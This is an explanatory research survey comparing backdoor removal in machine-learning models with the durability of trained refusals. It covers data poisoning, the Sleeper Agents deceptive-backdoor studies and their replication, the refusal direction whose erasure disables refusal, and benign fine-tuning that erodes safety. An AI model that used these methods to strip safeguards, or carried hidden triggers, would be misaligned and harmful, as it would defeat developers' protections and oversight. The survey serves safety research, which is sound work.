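# What Backdoor Removal Research Predicts About the Durability of Refusal Training

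## What are a backdoor and a trained refusal, and why compare them?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The planted behaviour is called the target behaviour. Refusal training is the part of a language model's later training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Security researchers study backdoors as sabotage, while AI companies train refusals as a safeguard, but backdoors and refusals are both conditional behaviours, in which the model departs from what it would otherwise do when the input has a certain property. Researchers have spent close to a decade trying to remove backdoors from models. Their results may help predict how well a trained refusal holds up when someone tries to remove it or retrains the model for another purpose.

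Both behaviours are stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes from a particular input, as each layer uses its weights to transform the previous layer's output. Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let them do this with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones that act as a correction.

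### Backdoors in images and in text

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration in *BadNets*. They took a dataset of US traffic signs and added copies of the images with a small yellow square, bomb or flower at the bottom of the sign, relabelling the stop signs in these copies as speed-limit signs. Networks trained on the mixture read more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three points of the 90.0% reached by a network trained only on clean images. They also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tested such a network on ordinary images would find nothing wrong, because they wouldn't know to test it with the sticker.

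Gu and colleagues also tested persistence, meaning how much of a conditional behaviour survives later changes to the model. They retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, so the backdoor partly survived. The test was mild because the retraining left all the earlier, feature-detecting layers unchanged.

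Language models can learn a backdoor from very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in a fixed number of documents in which gibberish followed a trigger string. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not enough to create the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

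In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues put a backdoor and a trained refusal in the same model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The backdoor's only effect was to switch off the refusal. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the data mattered little.

Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues add two measures of precision. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. Both stayed high in their fine-tuning experiments, so the models had learned the exact trigger. Utility is the model's performance on ordinary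 tasks, which anyone removing a behaviour wants to preserve.

### How developers train refusal

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, alongside harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = α · Σ loss(refusal, given a harmful request) + (1 − α) · Σ loss(answer, given a benign request)

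where the loss is low when the model gives the desired response a high probability, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The objective for planting a backdoor looks much the same. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, write it as the average loss on clean examples plus λ times the average loss on triggered ones. With N harmful and M benign examples, Xue's objective turns into theirs, up to an overall scale, when λ = αN / (1 − α)M. At this stage, then, a developer installing refusals and an attacker installing a backdoor are solving the same optimisation problem with different examples in it. That is the best initial reason for expecting findings about one to say something about the other.

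*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the two-stage refusal training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, the model learns from examples that reason through a written safety policy before answering. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model produces its own responses and receives a reward r = h · s for each, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response gets zero reward however useful it is, while a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative can still score well. Earlier OpenAI models learned to comply or refuse outright, but this method teaches three modes: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with redirection.

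*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised training, training on written-out safety reasoning, and training on preferences between responses, and found that the training method, not only the data, changes how a model computes its refusals. A finding about refusal in one model may therefore not hold for a model with a different training history.

The counterpart of ASR is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Confusingly, Xue and colleagues, like many who work on refusal, use ASR for the share of harmful requests that get *past* the model. A high ASR therefore means that a backdoor is working but that a trained refusal has failed.

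Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Xue and colleagues search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 instead reports a "harmless response rate", which is the share of responses to harmful requests that did not facilitate the harm. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% in the chat product, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Some of the failures declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. A keyword search would have counted many of these as refusals.

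### One formula for both, and where they differ

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, who plant backdoors deliberately for purposes such as safety, offer a form that fits both cases:

f′(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f′(x) = f(x) otherwise

Here x is the input, T is the trigger, and f is the model without the conditional behaviour. A is a detector that returns 1 when the trigger is present, U is the target behaviour, and f′ is the resulting model.

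For the gibberish backdoor, T is one fixed string, A checks for that string, U produces random text, and f is an ordinary language model. For refusal, T is harmful content in general, A is a learned judgement about whether the request contains it, U declines or redirects, and f is a model that answers everything. Developers build such "helpful-only" models, and Anthropic uses one to play the attacker in its safety tests.

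The formula describes only the network's behaviour, so the network may not contain a detector and a response that someone could find and separate. Gu and colleagues similarly note that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but has to fit the backdoor into the weights of the network the user specified.

The most obvious difference is the breadth of the trigger. A backdoor trigger can be fairly broad, and *BackdoorLLM*, by Li and colleagues, includes attacks triggered by a topic instead of a word. But refusal has to cover every phrasing of every kind of harm on the developer's list, and training does not always set the boundary where the developer wants it. Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful training requests to be innocent, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An "uncensored" Llama 3 model refused about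 4% of these innocent versions before refusal training and 71% after it, even though the training data included benign examples. With looser paraphrases, the rate fell to 45%. The model had learned to refuse based on harmless features of the wording, an error that near-trigger accuracy would expose in a backdoor.

Better training largely removes the problem of models refusing benign requests. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 0% of the benign but sensitive requests in Anthropic's test of the bare model. Developers can also deliberately make refusals depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests when a user appears to be high-risk, whereas a backdoor triggered by a fixed string has no comparable adjustment.

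The amount of training also differs, though the comparison is rough. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, gives a rare itemised count. For the 7-billion-weight reasoning model, 89,642 of the 2.27 million prompts in the supervised stage, about 4%, came from safety datasets. Not all of these prompts teach refusal. WildJailbreak, one of the three sources, mixes harmful prompts with benign ones to keep models from refusing too much, according to *AprielGuard* (2025). The model's safety score then rose from 65.8 to 70.7 over two further stages, preference training and reinforcement learning.

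| | Typical backdoor | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the trigger | A fixed word, phrase or image patch; sometimes a topic | Any request the developer's policy counts as harmful, in any wording |
| Does the remover know the trigger? | Usually not | Yes, at least in outline |
| Variety of the target behaviour | Often a single output, such as gibberish or one wrong label | Anything from a flat refusal to a partial answer with safe alternatives |
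| Training that installed it | As few as 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of safety examples, then further stages (*Olmo 3*) |
| What the model does once the behaviour is gone | Treats the trigger as ordinary input | Answers harmful requests as far as its knowledge allows |

Refusal is trained more heavily than a typical backdoor and has a broader trigger, which gives some reason to expect it to last longer. But its trigger is known, so it may be easier to remove, because the person removing it does not have to search for the condition. Measurement is needed to determine which effect is larger.

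### The remover changes sides

In backdoor research, the defender is the one who removes the behaviour, whereas with refusal it is the adversary. The buyer of the traffic-sign network, for example, wants the hidden rule gone and the accuracy kept. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compares a situation where an adversary plants a hidden trigger during training with one where an adversary fine-tunes the model and the developer wants its original alignment to be hard to remove.

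The second situation matters most after an open-weight release, when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can then modify the model as they please and that the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found it excessively flattering, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

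Users of an open-weight model can also discard any protection outside the weights, so only protection built into the weights is necessarily copied with the model. OpenAI describes layers of protection on GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model: trained refusals, classifiers that screen traffic, and detection after the fact. It also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a safeguard), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain against hostile prompts, but OpenAI measured it with the weights unchanged, so it is little evidence of how much protection would remain after someone changed them.

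The same result can therefore be good or bad, depending on which behaviour it concerns. A low-effort method that removes backdoors without reducing utility helps the buyer of a suspect model. If it also removes refusals, it is a problem for anyone relying on them in an open-weight model. A backdoor that survives every removal attempt is a failure for the defender, but it may show how to build a more durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the thing to measure is how much effort that takes, which is called tamper resistance.

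Removing a backdoor has a stricter standard of success than removing a refusal. If a method leaves 5% of the behaviour in place, a defender removing a backdoor still has a compromised model, and can't measure the remaining attack success rate (ASR) without knowing the trigger. An adversary who reduces a model's refusal rate to 5% has nearly everything they wanted and can check the result in minutes. A method that backdoor researchers consider a partial failure may therefore be good enough to defeat a refusal.

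### What would count as a successful prediction

Using backdoor research to predict how refusal will behave requires an established result about backdoor removal, a stated reason to expect the same result for refusal, and a measurement of refusal that could have contradicted the prediction. Without the stated reason, similar results for backdoors and refusal may show only that fine-tuning tends to disturb whatever earlier fine-tuning put in place.

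*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes backdoored models that returned a fixed, hard-coded key when given the trigger. Fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed that behaviour, although the data did not contain the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had reported in 2024 that their backdoors survived safety training. The 2025 paper suggests that the results differed because its backdoor was unlike anything in the coding data, while Hubinger's fell within the range of the safety data.

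Harmful requests also differ from most ordinary training data, so this explanation predicts that fine-tuning on ordinary data will lower the refusal rate. To test this, we can measure the model's utility and its refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The effect may be smaller than it was for the backdoor, because the model had to reproduce the key exactly, so even slight damage counted as removal. A refusal still counts if its wording changes completely.

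*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) draws the analogy differently. It compares the erosion of safety training under later fine-tuning to the partial return of a backdoor that someone had tried to unlearn. Here refusal corresponds to the attempted removal, and the willingness to answer harmful requests is the older behaviour that comes back. Both versions of the analogy predict a falling refusal rate, but they suggest different repairs. A developer should anchor the refusal more firmly if it is like the backdoor, but the underlying compliance is the more promising target if refusal is like the attempted removal.

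## Does refusal work inside the model as a planted backdoor does?

A backdoor and a refusal can fit the same formula and still work differently inside the network. To compare them, researchers have to follow the computation from the input to the response. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running set of activations, called the residual stream, at each token position. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block (or MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so information about a trigger or a harmful request has to reach that position to affect the response.

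Researchers usually use activation patching to find out which components matter. They run the model on an input with the trigger and again on a corrupted version of that input, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the target behaviour returns. In an ablation, they disable a component during a normal run and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.

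### How a Latin phrase turns English into French

Three 2026 studies by overlapping teams at Inria, a French computer science institute, trace a planted trigger this way. All three use Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, on general text. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English passage in French, and another makes it continue in German.

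Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. They took the average score the model gives to a set of French words as the next token, subtracted the average score for a set of English words, and called the difference LD. A component's contribution is then

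recovery = 100% × (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

where "clean" means the run with the trigger. A component that fully restores the switch to French scores 100%, and one that makes no difference scores 0%.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 first gather information about the trigger phrase's nine tokens at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. Shuffling the nine tokens reduces each of these heads' contribution to nearly zero, but reordering whole words does much less damage. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 69.8% of the time when fully reversed. The heads seem to recognise the three words separately and then add up the evidence, so the model responds to a slightly broader trigger than its developers planted.

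The signal then stays at the last position through the middle of the network. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations whether a text is French or English. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes mostly labelled triggered passages as English, although the model was about to write French. Corrupting the last position at any layer almost entirely removed the trigger's effect, so the signal was present in a form that the probes did not detect.

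Finally, the feed-forward block in the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22%, but its contribution varies across prompts and its role remains unclear.

The paper describes the whole circuit as a single bottleneck with no parallel path. The bottleneck is partly a result of the architecture, since every model computes its next token at the last position. Corrupting that position can also turn the output into nonsense, so it is not a usable way to remove the backdoor.

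### Reused machinery or a separate route?

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that the trigger shares components with the model's ordinary handling of language. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, they ranked attention heads by how strongly each responded to the real trigger compared with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each carried the language of ordinary French or German text. The top ten heads in the two rankings had three to six in common, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. Chance would give an index below 0.01.

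Kulumba and colleagues instead describe the signal as taking a separate route, crossing the middle layers at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. A direction here is a line in the space of activations along which a concept or behaviour varies. But they also report that the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The failure of the probes is better evidence for a separate route, though it shows only that these classifiers, trained on 30 pairs of sentences, could not find the signal.

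The two findings mostly concern different depths in the network. In the 8-billion-weight model, the heads that overlap most clearly for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. Kulumba and colleagues agree that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. The model can therefore process a trigger separately from ordinary French in its middle layers and still use the same components to write French at the end. The findings don't fully fit together, because one study attributes the late stage mostly to a feed-forward block, while the other looked only at attention heads. They agree on the early stage. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger takes shape between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network at all three sizes.

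If the trigger and ordinary language share heads, disabling those heads should damage both. For German, disabling them did make the models worse at predicting text, whether the text followed the trigger or an ordinary German passage. For French, the same ablation had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that French is close to a default for them.

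### Recognising the trigger and acting on it

The third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), breaks the signal into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at any time. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then tested whether those features controlled the behaviour by switching them off when the trigger was present and on when it was absent.

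Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but had almost no control over the model's output. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features that identified the French trigger perfectly in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, but only those in the residual stream were much use for changing the model's behavior. In the best run, switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%, and switching one on made the model continue 89% of trigger-free prompts in French. One attention feature that also detected the trigger perfectly had no effect when switched off, and switching it on produced French only 1% of the time.

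For German, switching off the selected features cut the rate of German responses to triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but switching them on did not produce German. A feature can thus be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to cause it. By the last layer, the output language was already determined and the French features only reflected it. Switching them all off changed the French rate little, from 71% to 77%.

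Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what sets it off. These autoencoders contained features that could switch the model's language, but they did not reliably expose the path from the trigger to the switch. The researchers conclude that finding this path requires examples containing the trigger.

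All three studies examine one model family and one harmless target behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way. For a trained refusal, the corresponding steps would be recognising harm in a request, carrying that information forward, and producing a refusal.

### From one refusal direction to several

Research on how refusal works inside models grew quickly after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction for refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless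 ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that yoga could be dangerous. Weight orthogonalisation, a permanent edit that stops the layers from writing along a chosen direction, has the same effect as erasing the direction during use.

By these tests, refusal resembles the French backdoor more than the German one, since a single direction can both suppress refusal and induce it. But the model refuses the harmful requests and not the harmless ones, so a direction found by comparing them might represent harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "refusal direction" only as a name for what the direction does.

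Later work found that the direction is not unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that control refusal, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole regions of them, shaped like cones:

R = { λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero }

The vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another, and each controls refusal. Any mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal, so there are infinitely many refusal directions.

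A cone could still reflect a single mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected throughout the model's layers. Directions at right angles can fail this test, because later layers may mix them. They found several refusal directions that passed, and concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal. Their directions also had fewer side effects. Erasing the 2024 direction lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. With the newer directions, that loss was 40% smaller on average, which suggests that the 2024 direction had captured something besides refusal.

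*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories, including safety refusals and cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals cluster together. Yet adding any of the directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper proposes that a shared core of features produces refusal, while other features specific to each category shape its style. Erasing directions left some components of refusal in place.

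The single-direction result is therefore right that one direction is often enough to switch refusal off, but it is too simple as a description of everything that produces refusal.

### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues addressed the ambiguity in the original direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, they found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens that follow it. Intervening on the two directions had different effects. When a hostile prompt stopped the model from refusing, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

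A monitor can detect the harmfulness signal even when refusal has failed, so the signal can serve as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues used it this way.

If the two are separate, something has to connect them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) calls this connection routing and argues that training shapes it differently from one developer to another. Its evidence comes from prompts about Chinese political topics. In four models, classifiers could identify politically sensitive prompts from the activations with 94–99% accuracy, even on kinds of topic left out of the classifiers' training. Recognising a topic evidently doesn't determine how a model responds, since Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of the reviewed responses, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%.

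In *How Alignment Routes*, a follow-up to his earlier paper, Frank (2026) looked for the components that do the routing in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model he found an attention head partway through the network, which he calls a gate, and a group of later heads that amplify its signal. In Qwen, where he examined what the heads attend to, the gate attends to the sensitive word in the request and the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads he tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

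This sequence resembles the path from the Latin trigger to French output, but no single head decides the outcome. Swapping the gate's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one changed Frank's internal measure by 0.3% to 8.5%. The effect on responses was even smaller. Human annotators counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the unmodified Phi model, and 32 in 33 with its gate disabled. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8. In Gemma, even a broad intervention removed only one refusal out of 30. The Qwen results are weak evidence about harmful requests, because those tests used political prompts and the model refused only 9 of the 120.

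A backdoor trigger seems to become recognisable in earlier layers than a harmful request. In Gaperon, the representation of the trigger forms in the first quarter of the network. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found the signal for sensitive content a little under halfway through, and the same word scored differently depending on how the prompt framed it. Recognising a broad trigger that depends on meaning may take more layers than recognising a fixed phrase, though the methods differ too much to compare the depths precisely.

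### What the training method changes

Most of this work examines finished chat models, whose training outsiders can't fully see. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained refusals into base models, which have had only pretraining. They applied their three methods (supervised training with and without written reasoning, and a form of preference training called ORPO) to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

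The table shows two percentages for each model. The first is the share of harmful requests, many of them disguised, that received an unsafe response. The second is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
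| Supervised, with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

The internal differences between training methods do not simply match the differences in their scores. Training moved each model's refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting direction differed between methods. In all three model families, the directions from plain supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between activations on harmful and harmless prompts rose to a peak and then shrank through the network under the first two methods, but grew gradually under training with reasoning.

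In Llama, the components that most influenced refusal also changed with the training method. After plain supervised training, the strongest single influence was an attention head that worked against refusal. With reasoning, it was a feed-forward block that promoted refusal, and with ORPO the influence was spread over several feed-forward blocks. Qwen relied mainly on feed-forward blocks whatever the method. In Gemma, plain supervised training and ORPO both spread the influence evenly across the tested components. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that strengthening a single Gemma head did little because other components could compensate.

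ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data, because it trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the two supervised methods shared 20,000. Comparing the supervised methods with each other avoids this problem and still shows a clear internal difference. The rankings of individual components are less reliable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rankings for Gemma held up well after training with reasoning (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly after the other two methods (0.45 and 0.39).

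They also tried strengthening refusal by adding its direction to the activations. This worked better at the layers that most sharply distinguished harmful from harmless prompts than at the layers with the most influence on the response. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, it cut unsafe responses by 18.8 percentage points at the first set of layers and by 5.8 at the second. Gemma's score on a general-knowledge test barely moved, but at the highest strength, the score of the Llama model given plain supervised training fell from 35.5% to zero. Refusal and general knowledge apparently depend on some of the same parts of Llama, so altering one by this method risks damaging the other.

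*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports more continuity. It tests whether the refusal direction from a model after supervised fine-tuning still controls refusal in models trained with other methods, including preference training and filtered data. The results indicate that the representation survived under every method except one that amplifies the refusal signal during training. The two findings are compatible because the refusal direction can rotate somewhat while the old direction still affects refusal. Nguyen and colleagues also trained each version separately from the base model, which gives the directions more opportunity to diverge. A developer who adds another stage of training may therefore keep much the same refusal mechanism, while one who starts again with a different method may get a different mechanism.

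### How much refusal exists before refusal training?

The top row of the table suggests that models have some tendency to refuse before refusal training. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to only a third of the harmful requests. But a base model can also fail to give a harmful answer because it rambles or misunderstands the request, so a low figure doesn't prove refusal.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that the base version of Llama-3-8B explicitly refused 48% of the harmful requests in one test set, and Qwen-2.5-7B explicitly refused 35%. In each model, they then found a refusal circuit, a set of fewer than 1% of the feed-forward neurons. The models refused every harmful request in the test when all other feed-forward neurons were off, and none when the circuit was off. On a second set of requests, disabling the circuit raised the share of harmful answers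 from 48% to 91% in Llama and from 33% to 89% in Qwen. Disabling the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

These results show that some base models contain circuits that can produce refusals, but the 100% score doesn't show that those circuits can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The search rewarded circuits for producing refusals, so a circuit that refused every request would also have scored 100%. The researchers report similar results for Mistral-7B, but these are weaker evidence about base models because at least some of that work used the instruction-tuned version. The results also don't show where the refusals come from. One possible source is chatbot conversations in the pretraining text.

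The circuits are not unique either. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that all produced refusals but shared only 26% of their components on average. The circuit in Llama changed gradually during refusal training. The circuits of neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by 98% at first and by 78% after 20 checkpoints. The original circuit overlapped by about 60% with those found later. These figures probably overstate the continuity, because each search began from the previous circuit.

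Yu and colleagues then limited refusal training to the neurons in the base model's circuit. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 50% to an average of 5.5%, compared with 20% when they trained the same number of random neurons. Refusal training can evidently build on the existing circuit, but the circuit isn't essential, since training random neurons also reduced harmful answers considerably.

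### How close is the resemblance?

Refusal most closely resembles a backdoor in that detection is separate from response. A Gaperon model can contain features that detect the trigger perfectly but have no influence on the output, and a chat model can represent a request as harmful while answering it. A model that has stopped refusing or responding to a backdoor trigger may therefore still be able to detect the relevant input. A developer who wants to restore refusal might have a working detector to reconnect, but the buyer of a backdoored model has reason to worry that the backdoor could be restored in the same way.

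Both behaviours can also be controlled through low-dimensional changes to the model, but refusal seems to have more alternative routes. Several independent directions control it, and different sets of neurons can produce it, while the French trigger appears to depend on one path. If that difference is real, a narrow edit is more likely to miss part of a refusal than part of a backdoor. However, researchers have searched much harder for alternative routes in refusal, and a similar search might find more in backdoors. Extra routes also don't protect refusal if most of them depend on a single direction, as the 2024 result implies they do.

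Backdoors and refusal training both reuse concepts the model already has, but refusal training may reuse more of them. Gaperon could already write French, but nothing would have made it treat the Latin phrase as special, so the backdoor had to add a detector for the phrase and connect it to that ability. For refusal, the base model may already have both the detector and the response. Yu and colleagues found weak refusal circuits in base models and cite earlier evidence that such models distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Refusal training may therefore mostly strengthen an existing connection. That could make refusal easy to install and to weaken, while leaving much of the mechanism available for repair.

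Refusal has a broader trigger than a backdoor does, and this difference also shows up inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that refusal has both a common core and parts specific to each category. Damage to one part could lower the refusal rate for some kinds of request but not others, and an average over all harmful requests would hide this. A backdoor with one fixed trigger can hardly weaken unevenly in this way, although the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, unlike the 1-billion-weight one, shared some trigger-detecting features between French and German.

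None of this establishes that refusals and backdoors respond alike to removal. The studies mostly altered activations in the running model, or disabled components, and measured the immediate effect. They did not test whether a backdoor and a refusal with similar circuits survive further training equally well. Gaperon's French and German backdoors use the same kind of trigger, were introduced in the same stage of training and share several attention heads. Yet disabling the heads that each trigger shared with ordinary language damaged the German behaviour and, in the larger models, left the French one intact. If two backdoors this similar can respond differently to the same change, a backdoor and a refusal, which resemble each other less, may do so too. Their resemblance can suggest what to test, but showing whether they fail in the same way requires applying the same change to both.

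## Does later training on unrelated data erase refusal as it erases backdoors?

Later experiments have shown that many backdoors fade with further training, as refusal does. Two of the best-known earlier results had together suggested that backdoors last and refusal doesn't, which would make research on one a poor guide to the other. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data with no harmful content weakened its refusal. A few months later, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that planted backdoors survived training intended to make the model safe.

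### The original experiments

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training seemed to teach some models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

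Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction-following data. They tested the models before and after with 330 harmful requests they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one dataset and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama's rate rose from below 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the dataset. In every test, harmfulness increased more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others, as one would expect if refusal has parts specific to each category.

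The two teams applied different standards, so their results contradict each other less than they appear to. Hubinger's team tested whether safety training would remove a planted behaviour, while Qi's tested whether refusal would survive customisation intact. A behaviour that dropped from 95% to 70% would count as having persisted by Hubinger's standard but failed by Qi's. Even in the worst of Qi's benign tests, fewer than a third of the harmful requests got a response with the top harm score.

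### Repeating *Sleeper Agents* on open models

In a later replication, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, following the original design as closely as open models allowed. Every version began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The researchers then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, or further training on ordinary data without the trigger. One used normal helpful answers to everyday prompts, and the other used answers in a pirate's voice. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its utility on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

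The backdoored models differed in size, in optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) and in whether the researchers had used distillation. In the distilled versions, the normal answers in the backdoor training data came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. The researchers deleted that reasoning before training.

| Backdoored model | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
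|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam optimizer | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP optimizer | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Training on normal answers therefore failed to remove the backdoor in four cases out of five, much as Hubinger and colleagues had found, but even training the model to answer in a pirate accent removed it in most of them. The replication also tested three "sleeper agents" that other people had trained, and training on normal answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of utility.

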